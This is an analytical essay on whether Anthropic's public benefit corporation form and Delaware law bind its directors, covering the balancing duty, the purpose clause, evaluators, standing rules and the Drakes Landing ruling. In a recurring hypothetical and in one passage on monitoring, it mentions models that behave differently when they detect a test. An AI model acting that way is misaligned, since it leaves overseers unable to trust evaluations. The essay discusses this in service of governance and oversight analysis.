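# Can Anthropic's public benefit corporation form bind its conduct? What legal scholars and practitioners say

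## What has Anthropic legally promised to do?

Anthropic, the artificial intelligence company that develops the Claude models, is incorporated in Delaware as a public benefit corporation (PBC). A PBC is a for-profit company with stockholders, but its founding charter, formally called the certificate of incorporation, must name at least one specific public benefit that the company will promote. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter defines a public benefit loosely, as any positive effect, or reduction of a negative one, on some category of people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their role as stockholders.

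The form also changes directors' duties. Section 365(a) requires the board to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company have no equivalent of this balancing requirement. *Berkeley Law professor* (Gadinis, 2026), an opinion piece by a Berkeley law professor, quotes a July 2026 decision of the Delaware Court of Chancery, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, in which the court contrasted PBC directors, who must balance, with ordinary directors, who must act "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization". *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports an example Gadinis gave the Associated Press. Elon Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter was so far above the valuation by the directors' advisers that,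 in Gadinis's view, refusing it would have breached the directors' duties, even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to police the public square. Directors of a PBC would have had other interests to weigh.

Anthropic has also set up its own Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and generally elect a majority of its board. The company listed its shares in November 2026, and by the end of that month Nolan (2026) was calling it a "$1 trillion public company" in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. The PBCs that listed before it, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller.

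Whether any of this binds Anthropic depends on which of three meanings of "bind" is used. It could mean that the law permits directors to give up profit for safety, that the law requires them to, or that someone can go to court to make them comply.

Descriptions of Anthropic's duty have varied between permission and requirement. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the outside lawyers who helped design the Trust, wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the PBC form "allows" the board to pursue all three interests. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says Delaware law "expressly permits" directors to balance these interests. By October 2026, Anthropic was telling investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, that it is "required to balance" them.

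The prospectus is closer to the statute, which uses the word "shall". But the older wording wasn't exactly wrong, because section 365(a) requires the board to balance three interests without ranking them or setting a minimum for any. A board that gives safety most of the weight has balanced them, and a board that gives it a little probably has too. Only stockholders with a large enough holding may sue, and the PBC safe harbor in section 365(b) protects nearly any decision that is informed and disinterested. Much therefore depends on whether the stated benefit is definite enough for anyone to tell when the board has neglected it.

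### The purpose clause

The balancing requirement applies only to the public benefit stated in Anthropic's charter, not to the other ways the company has described its mission. The prospectus gives that benefit as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", with "the long-term benefit of humanity" as the aim. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) looked through copies of the certificates that Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from the State of Delaware, and found that the first version, from 2021, gave the aim as the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". The later certificates, up to 2024, use the "long term benefit" wording. The blog analysis *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* lists this clause among the few parts of the document that are not standard corporate text.

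The statute asks for a "specific" public benefit. How specific is this one?

"Responsibly" could mean following the industry's usual practice, following Anthropic's own published policies (which the company can rewrite), or taking no avoidable risk of catastrophe. The clause doesn't specify which of these very different standards applies. "Long-term benefit" is even harder to interpret, because there is no set date for checking whether it has been achieved. Because the beneficiary is all of humanity, directors can weigh losses to some people against gains to others. The clause also sets no baseline, so benefit could be measured against a world without advanced AI or one where a less careful rival builds it first.

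The second baseline, which is roughly the one Anthropic's founders hold, makes the clause very easy to satisfy. Morley and colleagues report that the founders believe safety and social benefit go together with commercial success, and that Anthropic can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. If they are right, growing the business itself serves the public benefit, and the two will seldom conflict on paper.

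The wording would still rule out some conduct. A board that never discussed the public benefit would breach the balancing requirement, whatever the benefit was. Directors who knowingly sold a model to people planning a massacre could not call it responsible development. But nobody expects to see these cases, and they do not help with the decisions an AI company's board faces.

In a more likely case, Anthropic finishes a new model and its safety staff advise against release. They say the model seems to notice when it is being tested, so its good test results prove little. A competitor will release a similar model within weeks. If the board holds the model back, it can write in its minutes that responsible development means not releasing what the company cannot assess, and that a few months of lost sales are trivial compared with the long-term interests of humanity. If the board releases the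 model, it can write that customers will otherwise move to a less careful developer, that the revenue pays for safety research, that the model will speed up medical work, and that close monitoring after release is the responsible way to learn about it. The board would be using the charter's words honestly in either case. A judge would have to decide which forecast about AI is better, and the clause gives no guidance on that.

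Anthropic has faced something like this choice. According to Gadinis, the founders' letter at the front of the prospectus says the company withheld its most capable model until it had built adequate safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". This is decent evidence about the people in charge but weaker evidence about the charter, since the same clause would also have allowed an immediate release. It isn't even clear that the delay went against stockholders' interests, since Gadinis points out that Anthropic sells mostly to banks, insurers, drugmakers and other enterprises, and that its business depends on trust. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". She wonders whether competition from open Chinese models will lead American labs to rethink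 their guardrails.

A charter can be tighter than this. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, is also a PBC, and its mission of ensuring that AI benefits humanity is no more precise than Anthropic's. But under OpenAI's charter the directors are to consider only that mission when they decide safety and security matters. Put the disputed model before an OpenAI board and one argument for release drops out: the directors may not count the lost sales as a loss to stockholders. They could still argue that release serves the mission, because a worse model would otherwise take its place, or because revenue keeps a careful developer at the frontier. So the clause narrows the reasons directors may use without settling the result. That is still more than Anthropic's purpose clause does, which leaves the stockholders' money on the scale for every decision, safety included. (How a court would fit OpenAI's clause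 together with the three-way balance in section 365(a) is not obvious.)

OpenAI was not entirely free to choose its structure. It began as a nonprofit, and Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, note that Delaware and California still regulate that nonprofit, which made it difficult for OpenAI to make its mission less binding when it restructured in 2025. Anthropic had no such regulator and chose its own wording.

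Anthropic stated its purpose in broad terms, as most PBCs do. In *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation*, Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon (2021) examined the purposes in PBCs' charters and found them generally too vague and aspirational to carry legal weight or reliably constrain the companies.

There is a serious case for a vague charter, though. Nobody drafting in 2021 could have listed the decisions an AI company would face five years later. Anthropic now warns in its prospectus, according to Gadinis's summary, that Claude writes most of the company's code and that the company may lose sight of its own processes as a result. A list of forbidden products would probably have missed that risk, and it might have forbidden the wrong things. For example, a ban on models with strong hacking skills would have kept Claude from the defenders who, by the company's count, have used it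 to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. Fried and Reiter think the difficulty is inherent because the goal of benefiting society, unlike profit, is "inevitably open-ended", so a firm can't write incentives that reward people for reaching it.

This argument seems right about substantive rules, but it is much less convincing about rules of priority and procedure, which don't depend on forecasts. OpenAI's clause, for example, mentions no particular technology. Anthropic's charter could likewise require the board to give written reasons whenever it releases a model against the advice of its safety staff, and that rule would not become outdated.

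### Reporting on the benefit

Requiring a company to say how it measures success might give a vague purpose some content, and section 366 of the Delaware Code partly does this. At least every two years, a PBC must give its stockholders a statement on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The statement must include the objectives the board has set, the standards the board has adopted to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. The board therefore chooses both the objectives and the standards, and the company assesses its own performance. The company does not have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its own charter or bylaws require it to.

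Anthropic does more than this minimum. It publishes its report and promises a new edition every year, with closing commentary from the Trust (Anthropic, 2026). Its *Public Benefit Report* page lists five "pillars" that the company uses to assess progress: the technical problems of AI safety are solved, safe practice is universal and backed by law, AI strengthens democracy and global stability, AI expands prosperity, and everyone shares in the benefits.

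These pillars are hopes for the state of the world. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, acknowledges in the foreword that the company controls some of the outcomes directly and can reach others only with partners. Missing a pillar therefore would not show that the board had failed in its duty. The evidence in the foreword is also not enough to judge whether directors are balancing profit against public benefit. For instance, the World Health Organization's Africa office now produces its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, instead of up to a day. That is a real benefit, but it is also a customer using the product. To judge the directors' balancing, a reader would want to see cases where profit and public benefit conflicted and an account of what the board gave up, which Section 366 does not require.

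What the company counts as mission work also overlaps with its commercial interests. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) lists safety research, applied biomedical research and discounts for nonprofits, and explains that all of these also have "for-profit value". The fund announced in that post is closer to a measurable sacrifice. Anthropic committed 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval, and the board may choose to add a further 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a baseline.

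Experts told Ortutay that the mechanisms described in the prospectus leave the company wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society. Kreps added that people inside the "Silicon Valley bubble" may sincerely believe they are doing good and never ask the right questions about measurement. The filing presents the Trust as a check on the balance, and its trustees are meant to have "sufficient independence to ensure we are striking this balance appropriately". That description does not specify the criteria the trustees will use.

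### Independent evaluation

Gadinis, writing four days after Anthropic filed the prospectus, looks for the remedy outside the company. Gadinis argues that a firm that wants the public's trust before the law catches up must choose its principles, apply them to concrete decisions, and monitor how it did. Gadinis rates Anthropic highly on the first two. Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety tests to what a model can do, and two rivals adopted similar frameworks within months.

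Monitoring is the weak point, because people who discover a failure inside their own company are tempted to hide it. At Enron, Lehman Brothers and FTX, insiders knew long before outsiders did. Monitoring an AI lab brings further problems. By Anthropic's own admission, its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, and its monitoring does not cover every deployment. These problems support having an independent evaluator, someone other than management who can see the failures and report them.

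In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that evaluators from the consulting firm would work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. It conceded that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic is paying Accenture, although Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reported that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) extended employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and said that METR would publish its results.

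*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the terms of METR's earlier arrangement with Anthropic. The reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expect different terms in future. Still, because Anthropic could have suppressed a bad review, it had not yet given anyone the kind of monitoring Gadinis has in mind.

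Anthropic has presented these arrangements as its own commitments, alongside a pledge it and other companies signed at the White House to use outside evaluators. Delaware law offers a way to make them firmer, because Section 366 lets a PBC's charter or bylaws require the company to use a third-party standard or obtain periodic outside certification. A company that wrote its evaluator into either document would be legally required to get the evaluation. The directors, not the evaluator, would still decide whether to release the disputed model. If they read and discussed the evaluator's warning before releasing the model, they would have made an informed decision, which is one of the requirements of the PBC safe harbor.

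## Who can sue if Anthropic neglects its public benefit?

Suppose the board releases the disputed model, the safety staff turn out to be right, and people get hurt. They can't sue the directors for neglecting the public benefit. Under section 365(b) of the Delaware Code, a PBC director owes no duty to anyone based on their interest in the stated benefit or any interest the company's conduct materially affects. Directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders. Anthropic's stated beneficiary is humanity, so almost no one the mission is meant to protect can bring this kind of suit.

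Injured people can still sue over the injury itself under ordinary law, as the plaintiffs in several wrongful-death cases against OpenAI are doing (Fortune, 2026). But those suits depend on whether a product harmed a particular person, so the court doesn't need to decide whether the board struck a proper balance. In Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Daniela Amodei writes that "we owe the public an honest accounting of our work". That may be a sincere moral commitment, but Delaware law requires an accounting only to stockholders.

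The rule has a sensible purpose. Almost any decision about a frontier model affects people who want opposite things. If patients waiting for a drug and workers afraid for their jobs could both sue over one release, the board would face a lawsuit whatever it did.

### The ownership threshold

Under Section 367, stockholders can sue only if they own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they file. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they need 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. The $2 million threshold is the lower one for any company worth more than $100 million. The Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) applied the ownership requirement to derivative suits, in which a stockholder sues on the company's behalf. The current text covers every type of action, so a plaintiff can't avoid the requirement by framing the claim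 differently.

Before the listing, the 2% requirement barred almost everyone from suing. At the $965 billion valuation given by inter.capital, 2% of Anthropic was worth about $19.3 billion. Fried and Reiter put each of the seven co-founders' stakes at slightly less than 2%, so not even Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could have sued alone. Two co-founders could have sued together, and Amazon, which has agreed to cap its stake at 12%, probably could have sued too (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The potential plaintiffs were therefore mostly the people running the company and the firms selling it computing power.

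At the $83 offer price, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion. The required stake is now about 0.00014% of Anthropic, and its dollar value has fallen almost ten-thousandfold. The offering raised $81.3 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first* (2026), enough for some 40,000 separate holdings of $2 million.

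The right to sue matters more at Anthropic than at most companies because its public stockholders have so little voting power. The founders hold 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters through a single Class F share. Lichtenberg quotes the filing's warning that ordinary holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. Ordinary holders who think the board has abandoned the mission can complain publicly, sell their shares, or sue.

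Section 367 leaves the other conditions for derivative suits in place. One is section 327, under which the plaintiff must generally have owned stock when the disputed decision was made. An advocacy group therefore can't wait for a reckless release and then buy stock in order to sue. It would have to hold the stock in advance, and hold more than the minimum, because the $2 million threshold applies on the filing date. At $83 a share, 24,100 shares would be enough, but if a scandal cut the price to $50, the group would need 40,000. Derivative plaintiffs must also ask the board to bring the claim itself, or persuade the court that asking would be pointless.

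The lower threshold also helps investors who want less safety spending. Someone who thinks the directors gave up too much profit needs the same $2 million. Suits of that kind seem the likelier result of the listing, since the plaintiffs would gain from winning them. (*Drakes Landing*, the one decided case, arose from a sale of control.)

### Why would a stockholder bother?

A stockholder who sues to protect the mission is asking a court to make the company earn less for the sake of the public, which most people who buy shares don't want. Suppose a holder with $2 million of stock wins an order delaying the disputed model, and the shares fall 1%. The holder loses $20,000 plus legal bills, the other stockholders together lose about $14 billion, and the benefit goes to the world at large.

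Roberto Tallarita, now an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, argued in *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose?* (2024) that AI labs can make a credible commitment only by giving outsiders both "actionable powers and strong incentives" to enforce it. Anthropic's listing has given many more outsiders the power to sue but has barely increased their incentive to do so.

The calculation might come out differently for some stockholders. A foundation that cares about AI safety could afford $2 million of stock and could sell it afterwards. Charities may also become some of Anthropic's largest stockholders. Each co-founder owns about 240 million shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, about $16 billion each at the offer price.

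But the founders choose who gets those shares. Rijo found two irrevocable proxies among the filing's exhibits that let Dario Amodei vote two charities' stock. The right to sue under section 367 depends on owning shares, and a proxy doesn't transfer ownership, so the charities could presumably still sue. But they seem unlikely to sue over decisions made by the man who votes their shares. Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund, which holds about $70 billion of stock, is an even less plausible plaintiff.

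Employees are better placed in one respect, because they may know about a failure long before outside investors do. Some will own enough stock to sue. But their savings and jobs are tied to the company. In the best-known precedent, OpenAI's board tried to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, apparently in part over the safety mission. Employees threatened to leave en masse for Microsoft, and Altman returned. Fried and Reiter attribute the directors' defeat to that threat. Loyalty to Altman may explain some of it, so the episode is weak evidence about what Anthropic's staff would do, but it shows that employees can use their leverage against a safety-minded board.

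The most interesting potential plaintiffs are broadly diversified investors, because they could have a purely financial reason to want Anthropic to show restraint. A pension fund might hold $1 billion in Anthropic and $200 billion in other assets. A suit that lowered Anthropic's share price by 5% would cost the fund $50 million, but the fund would still come out ahead if the suit prevented a loss of more than 0.025% on its other holdings. A serious AI accident could easily cause a larger loss than that.

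But restraining one company may not prevent the accident. Fried and Reiter expect less constrained firms to quickly take the opportunities a constrained firm gives up. If a rival releases a similar model a month later, the pension fund has paid for a lawsuit and still bears the risk. Each fund would also rather let another fund pay for the case. So the funds' incentive to sue is probably too weak to produce many suits, unless a plaintiff can point to a danger specific to Anthropic.

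Pension funds want access to the courts. In June, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Pushed to Stay in Delaware* (2026) reported that shareholder proponents wanted both companies to stay in Delaware for that reason. Kyle Seeley, head of stewardship at the New York State Common Retirement Fund, said avoiding Texas, where SpaceX had moved, would address many concerns. Anthropic stayed in Delaware. But wanting the option to sue doesn't mean the funds plan to use it on behalf of humanity.

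### What a court could order

Damages are mostly unavailable. Delaware lets a charter include an exculpation clause, which frees directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under section 365(c), a failure to balance doesn't count as disloyalty or bad faith for this purpose unless the director has a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. Owning stock doesn't by itself create such a conflict, so a plaintiff couldn't rely solely on the fact that Dario and Daniela Amodei, who both sit on the board, each hold shares worth about $20 billion. Fried and Reiter, discussing the same rule at OpenAI, note that it weakens the financial incentive to sue, even for someone convinced that the directors failed.

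A charter could opt out and treat a failure to balance as disloyalty, but that wouldn't help much in a suit over the company's mission. Damages in a derivative suit compensate the company for its losses, and a board that chose profit over safety may well have made the company richer, while the people who bore the loss aren't parties to the suit.

The remaining remedies are court orders that require the board to act or to stop acting. A court could declare that the directors had breached the balancing requirement, block a transaction, or in principle halt a release. To halt a release, a plaintiff would have to learn of the dispute in time, and outsiders generally won't. Tallarita saw the same weakness in Elon Musk's suit accusing OpenAI of betraying its mission, because Musk had little public information about the company's inner workings and had to guess the rest. Stockholders can request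 company records, but a model can be released within weeks, so the records may arrive too late.

A judge who did find a breach would probably rather send the decision back to the board than choose a release date. The board could then discuss the decision more fully and release the model anyway. The suit could still delay the release somewhat, and litigation can reveal facts that a company would rather keep private. The jury ruled against Musk in May 2026, but during his case, Fortune reports, former OpenAI directors testified publicly that Altman had misled them.

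Where the case is heard could also matter. Delaware companies often use their charters or bylaws to send claims about directors' duties to the Court of Chancery, which sits without a jury. In 2025 California's Supreme Court unanimously held that the loss of a jury is not enough to make such a clause unenforceable, according to Bloomberg Law's *Delaware Forum Selection Clause Binds California Shareholders* (2025). If Anthropic has such a clause, even stockholders near its San Francisco headquarters would probably have to bring these claims before a Delaware judge.

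### Securities law as a substitute

Gadinis puts more hope in disclosure. As a public company, Anthropic must answer investors' questions, and Gadinis told Ortutay that this incentive to be transparent could be as powerful as the other mechanisms in its corporate structure. Securities law requires some of this disclosure, and investors can sue over material falsehoods without meeting the section 367 threshold.

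A securities-fraud suit, however, enforces the company's duty not to deceive investors, rather than the board's duty to balance their interests with the public benefit. The plaintiff has to show that the deception cost investors money. If Anthropic announced that it was dropping a safeguard to keep up with a competitor, and described the risks accurately, investors would have no fraud claim, however badly the board had balanced those interests. Companies may also be able to move these cases out of court. *Delaware Law Permits Companies to Adopt Mandatory Arbitration Clauses* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) argues that Delaware law allows charters to require arbitration of federal securities claims.

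### Attorneys general and OpenAI

State attorneys general might be able to take action against OpenAI without owning stock, because they supervise charities and the nonprofit OpenAI grew out of, now the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company. In California, according to a petition published by the San Francisco Foundation, the attorney general can investigate a charity's transactions and enforce the purposes to which its assets are dedicated.

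Tallarita doubted in March 2024 that enforcement by attorneys general would achieve much, calling them "too busy and understaffed to police nonprofit organizations". Fried and Reiter share this doubt and add that attorneys general may lack the will or the political clout to act.

Events since then count partly against Tallarita. OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have left its nonprofit doing philanthropy with no explicit connection to AI safety. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to protect the nonprofit's charitable purpose. The letter quotes Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, as saying that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". Both attorneys general scrutinized the plan. According to CalMatters, the eventual deal lets the nonprofit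 appoint directors of the for-profit company and intervene on safety through a special committee.

A corporate restructuring is about the easiest thing for a busy official to police, though, because it happens once, in public, with lawyers on every side. Deciding whether a particular model was safe to release takes technical staff and continuous access, and Tallarita's point about resources still seems right there. The attorneys general also have clearer authority over the foundation than over the ordinary business decisions of the company beneath it. An article in Tech Policy Press suggested that an independent commission of subject-matter experts could handle enforcement instead.

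No charity controls Anthropic. Its Trust is a noncharitable purpose trust, whose terms some stockholders may enforce, so the attorneys general don't supervise it as they do OpenAI's foundation. If that foundation strays from its mission, a public official can sue and would lose no money by winning. Enforcement of Anthropic's balancing requirement depends on stockholders, who would usually lose money if they won.

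## How closely would a court examine the directors' decision?

A stockholder who meets the ownership threshold still has to persuade a judge that the directors did something wrong. Delaware law distinguishes the standard of conduct, which is what directors should do, from the standard of review, which is the test a judge applies to decide whether they did it. The standard of review is usually much easier to meet, so a judge may uphold a decision that fell short of what the directors should have done.

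The balancing requirement is the standard of conduct for PBC directors. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) wrote on the day of the *Drakes Landing* ruling that directors "can and must balance" the three interests. How strictly a court would enforce that duty depends on the standard of review, and Delaware has three. Under the business judgment rule, judges presume that disinterested, informed directors acted properly. Carelessness counts against the directors only if it amounts to gross negligence, which in Delaware corporate law means something close to recklessness. Under enhanced scrutiny, which applies mainly when directors sell control of a company, judges examine whether the directors acted reasonably. Entire fairness, the strictest standard, generally applies when the people approving a deal have a conflict of interest, and judges then examine whether both the price and the dealing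 were fair.

Section 365(b) also gives PBC directors a safe harbor. When a decision involves the balancing requirement, it treats a director as having satisfied their duties if the decision was informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Interpreting this provision in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, Nathan Cook (2026), a judge on the Court of Chancery, put the burden on the plaintiff, who must allege facts suggesting that the directors failed at least one of these conditions.

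### The conditions of the safe harbor

A director is disinterested if they have no personal stake in the decision beyond what the stockholders share. Owning stock doesn't by itself create a conflict, unless it would at an ordinary company too. Directors also aren't conflicted merely because a party to the deal chose them for the board, as Cook noted. A plaintiff suing Anthropic's directors would need to point to a more specific interest, such as a director's stake in a customer or competitor.

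The statute doesn't define "informed". Cook gave the word its ordinary meaning and drew on the general Delaware rule that directors must gather all the material information reasonably available before they decide. The opinion leaves open how badly directors must fail at this before they lose the safe harbor. They would lose it only for gross negligence under the business judgment rule, but unreasonable efforts would be enough under enhanced scrutiny, which some would argue applies to a sale of control. Most of Anthropic's decisions don't involve a sale of control, so a plaintiff would probably have to show gross negligence.

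The "sound judgment" condition sounds as if it would let a judge ask whether the decision was sensible. Cook read it much more narrowly, as a test for waste, in which the company would "literally have to get nothing whatsoever for what it gave". This matters a lot for a company with a public mission. Waste depends on what the company received, not on what the public lost, so a reckless release that earned good money would not be waste. (Cook was considering a loan, and a judge looking at a release that had hurt people might find a way to read the words more broadly.)

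Directors who meet all the safe harbor's conditions have committed no breach, so a court has no basis for awarding damages or issuing an order against them. Exculpation protects them less, because it only spares them from paying damages and a plaintiff can still ask for a court order. Cook pointed out that the safe harbor also protects outsiders, because nobody can aid and abet a breach that didn't happen. For example, if a stockholder accused one of Anthropic's cloud suppliers of pushing the board into an early release, the safe harbor would defeat that claim.

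If the directors never considered the public benefit, they fall outside the safe harbor, but Section 365(c) still shields them from damages unless they have a conflict of interest or the charter opts out. The Delaware Code applies the same rule to indemnification, the company's payment of directors' legal costs and liabilities. Directors without a conflict could therefore ignore the public benefit completely and owe no damages if their company has the customary exculpation clause.

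Cook read the provision this way but did not rule on it, because the defendants hadn't relied on it. Cook also did not decide whose conflict counts. If only conflicts among the people who made the decision count, a board with one conflicted member can keep the protection by handing the decision to a committee of the others. The protection is easier to lose if a conflict anywhere on the board is enough.

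### The MPower rescue

MPower Financing, the company in *Drakes Landing*, is a PBC that lends to international students who want to study in the United States. It had lent more than $600 million and seemed close to making a profit in late 2024. But its debt agreements required it to hold at least $17 million in cash by January 31, 2025, and it had tried and failed to sell new stock at more than $20 a share.

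Two investment firms, Tilden Park and King Street, already held nearly $109 million of MPower's debt and about 25% of its stock. The day before the deadline, they offered a $20 million rescue loan in return for the right to convert the old debt into stock at $2.04 a share, a price they later raised to $2.25. MPower's previous financing round, in 2021, had valued the shares at $15.50. Conversion would raise the two firms' stake to nearly 85% and cut everyone else's from about 75% to 15%.

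The board approved the terms the next day but kept the right to look for better ones. Two directors chosen by Tilden Park did not vote. In February the board gave the decision to a committee of three independent directors. A lawyer for MPower recommended putting the deal to a stockholder vote, and the chief executive agreed, but one of Tilden Park's directors objected.

The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, Gordian, and told Gordian to look for a deal that diluted the other stockholders less. Outside bidders had nine days to study the company and submit terms. According to the complaint, Gordian didn't approach obvious candidates such as the student lender Sallie Mae, and it turned away a group of existing stockholders who offered to raise $20 million themselves. In mid-March, holders of more than half the stock wrote to the board to object and ask for a vote. The committee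 approved the deal on March 28 without a stockholder vote. By then the loan had grown to about $28 million, and the lenders had obtained the right to appoint seven directors and to veto new stock, new debt, mergers and the hiring or firing of managers.

Stockholders with nearly 30% of the shares sued in August 2025. Cook refused to speed up the case and dismissed it with prejudice on July 29, 2026, so the stockholders can't bring the same claims again.

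At an ordinary company these plaintiffs would have relied on the *Revlon* doctrine, named for a 1986 case, which requires directors who sell control to seek the best price reasonably available for the stockholders. Cook observed that Delaware judges have used *Revlon* to mean both this duty and a stricter review of how the directors went about the sale. The duty cannot apply to PBC directors, because they must balance three interests rather than pursue only one. The stricter review might still apply, because directors selling control of any company are tempted to favor themselves or a preferred buyer. Cook called this possibility "PBC" enhanced scrutiny and left it undecided, because the plaintiffs hadn't overcome the safe harbor.

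Reed Smith's *Decision of First Impression* notes that the court dismissed the claims without addressing how this scrutiny would work. The opinion does suggest, in one sentence, that a judge might ask whether the directors' balancing "fell outside the range of reasonableness". It also cites a 2014 article by Frederick Alexander and colleagues that describes a more detailed approach, in which a judge would ask whether the directors had acted reasonably to get the most total value out of the sale, but would defer to them on how they divided that value between stockholders and the public.

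A sale of control looks remote because Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the general stockholder vote. So the ruling on the best price probably matters less to the company than the passages on the safe harbor, which would also apply to ordinary decisions about a model.

### What the stockholders didn't plead

*Drakes Landing* is a limited precedent on whether the balancing requirement protects the public. It is a trial court decision, so it does not bind the Delaware Supreme Court, and there are few related cases. Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that trade on public markets or plan to, but describes the case law on their directors' duties as scarce.

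The plaintiffs conceded that the committee was disinterested and that they had no facts showing gross negligence. Their complaint about the search for other lenders concerned only the stockholders' money, not MPower's students or its educational mission, so nobody in the case argued for the public benefit.

The plaintiffs didn't claim until a later brief that the committee had done no balancing. Their evidence was that the record showed no sign of any. Cook rejected the claim because plaintiffs can't add allegations in a brief, and because no specific facts supported it. The plaintiffs never asked for MPower's records under section 220, which lets stockholders inspect a company's books, so they couldn't ask the judge to assume that the missing documents would have helped them.

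The closing pages of the opinion suggest how a better-prepared plaintiff might proceed. Cook thought it "conceivable" that a complaint could show bad faith if it alleged that the board had "utterly failed" even to try to weigh the three interests. Cook then largely qualified this by citing section 365(c), which protects directors without a conflict. A plaintiff who proved that the board had done no balancing at all might therefore win an order against it, but probably not damages.

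A stockholder worried about Anthropic's mission would sensibly start with a section 220 request for records. The $2 million threshold applies to suits that enforce the balancing requirement, so a smaller holder could presumably still make the request. If the minutes showed that the directors had spent an hour on revenue and competitors before a release and had never mentioned safety, the stockholder would have the kind of fact the MPower stockholders lacked. But any well-advised board can anticipate this and add a paragraph on each interest to its minutes with little effort, so one likely effect of the ruling is that boards will keep better minutes.

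Even good records might not be enough, because Cook described the "informed" condition ambiguously. To show that directors didn't take reasonable steps to inform themselves, Cook wrote, a plaintiff must allege a failure "as to the three interests" they have to balance. It's unclear whether ignoring one of the three is enough or the plaintiff must show that the directors neglected all of them. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, say that the plaintiffs "did not challenge the totality" of the committee's balancing obligations, which leans toward requiring neglect of all three. On that reading, a board that studied its finances carefully and never thought about safety would still count as informed. That would leave almost nothing of the balancing requirement, so a later judge would probably avoid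 this reading, though the opinion doesn't rule it out.

### A risky release and a costly delay

Suppose the board releases the disputed model against the safety staff's advice, and a stockholder sues, claiming that the directors sacrificed the public's interests for profit.

In the opposite case, a stockholder would claim that the directors sacrificed profit for the public, and a real decision at Anthropic provides a close example. In November 2026, Dario Amodei disclosed a delay in training, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. According to the paragraph quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks. Amodei said the company mainly wanted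 time to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He also called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Suppose the board approved the delay and a stockholder sued over it.

Neither decision involves selling control of the company, so each plaintiff has only a weak argument for enhanced scrutiny and has to overcome the safe harbor.

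Directors who own stock may gain from the release and lose from the delay, but owning stock does not by itself create a conflict of interest. The plaintiffs would need to find something like a director's investment in a customer waiting for the new model, or in a rival that benefited from the delay.

We can assume the directors read the relevant material before each decision. Before the release, they saw the safety staff's objections, the test results and the sales forecasts. Before the delay, they saw an assessment of the security weaknesses and an estimate of the ground Anthropic would lose. Each plaintiff can argue that the directors gave too much weight to the wrong document, but that challenges how they weighed the information, not whether they had it. The first plaintiff would have a stronger case if the safety staff's warning had never reached the board. Even then, if executives had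 withheld it, the directors might have been uninformed without being grossly negligent.

A waste claim would fail for both plaintiffs. The release brings in revenue, and the delay allows better security and more work on alignment. Amodei called the delay substantial, but that doesn't help the second plaintiff, because giving up a lot in return for a real benefit isn't waste.

Both suits would probably fail on a motion to dismiss, as *Drakes Landing* did. The form protects the directors' discretion in both directions.

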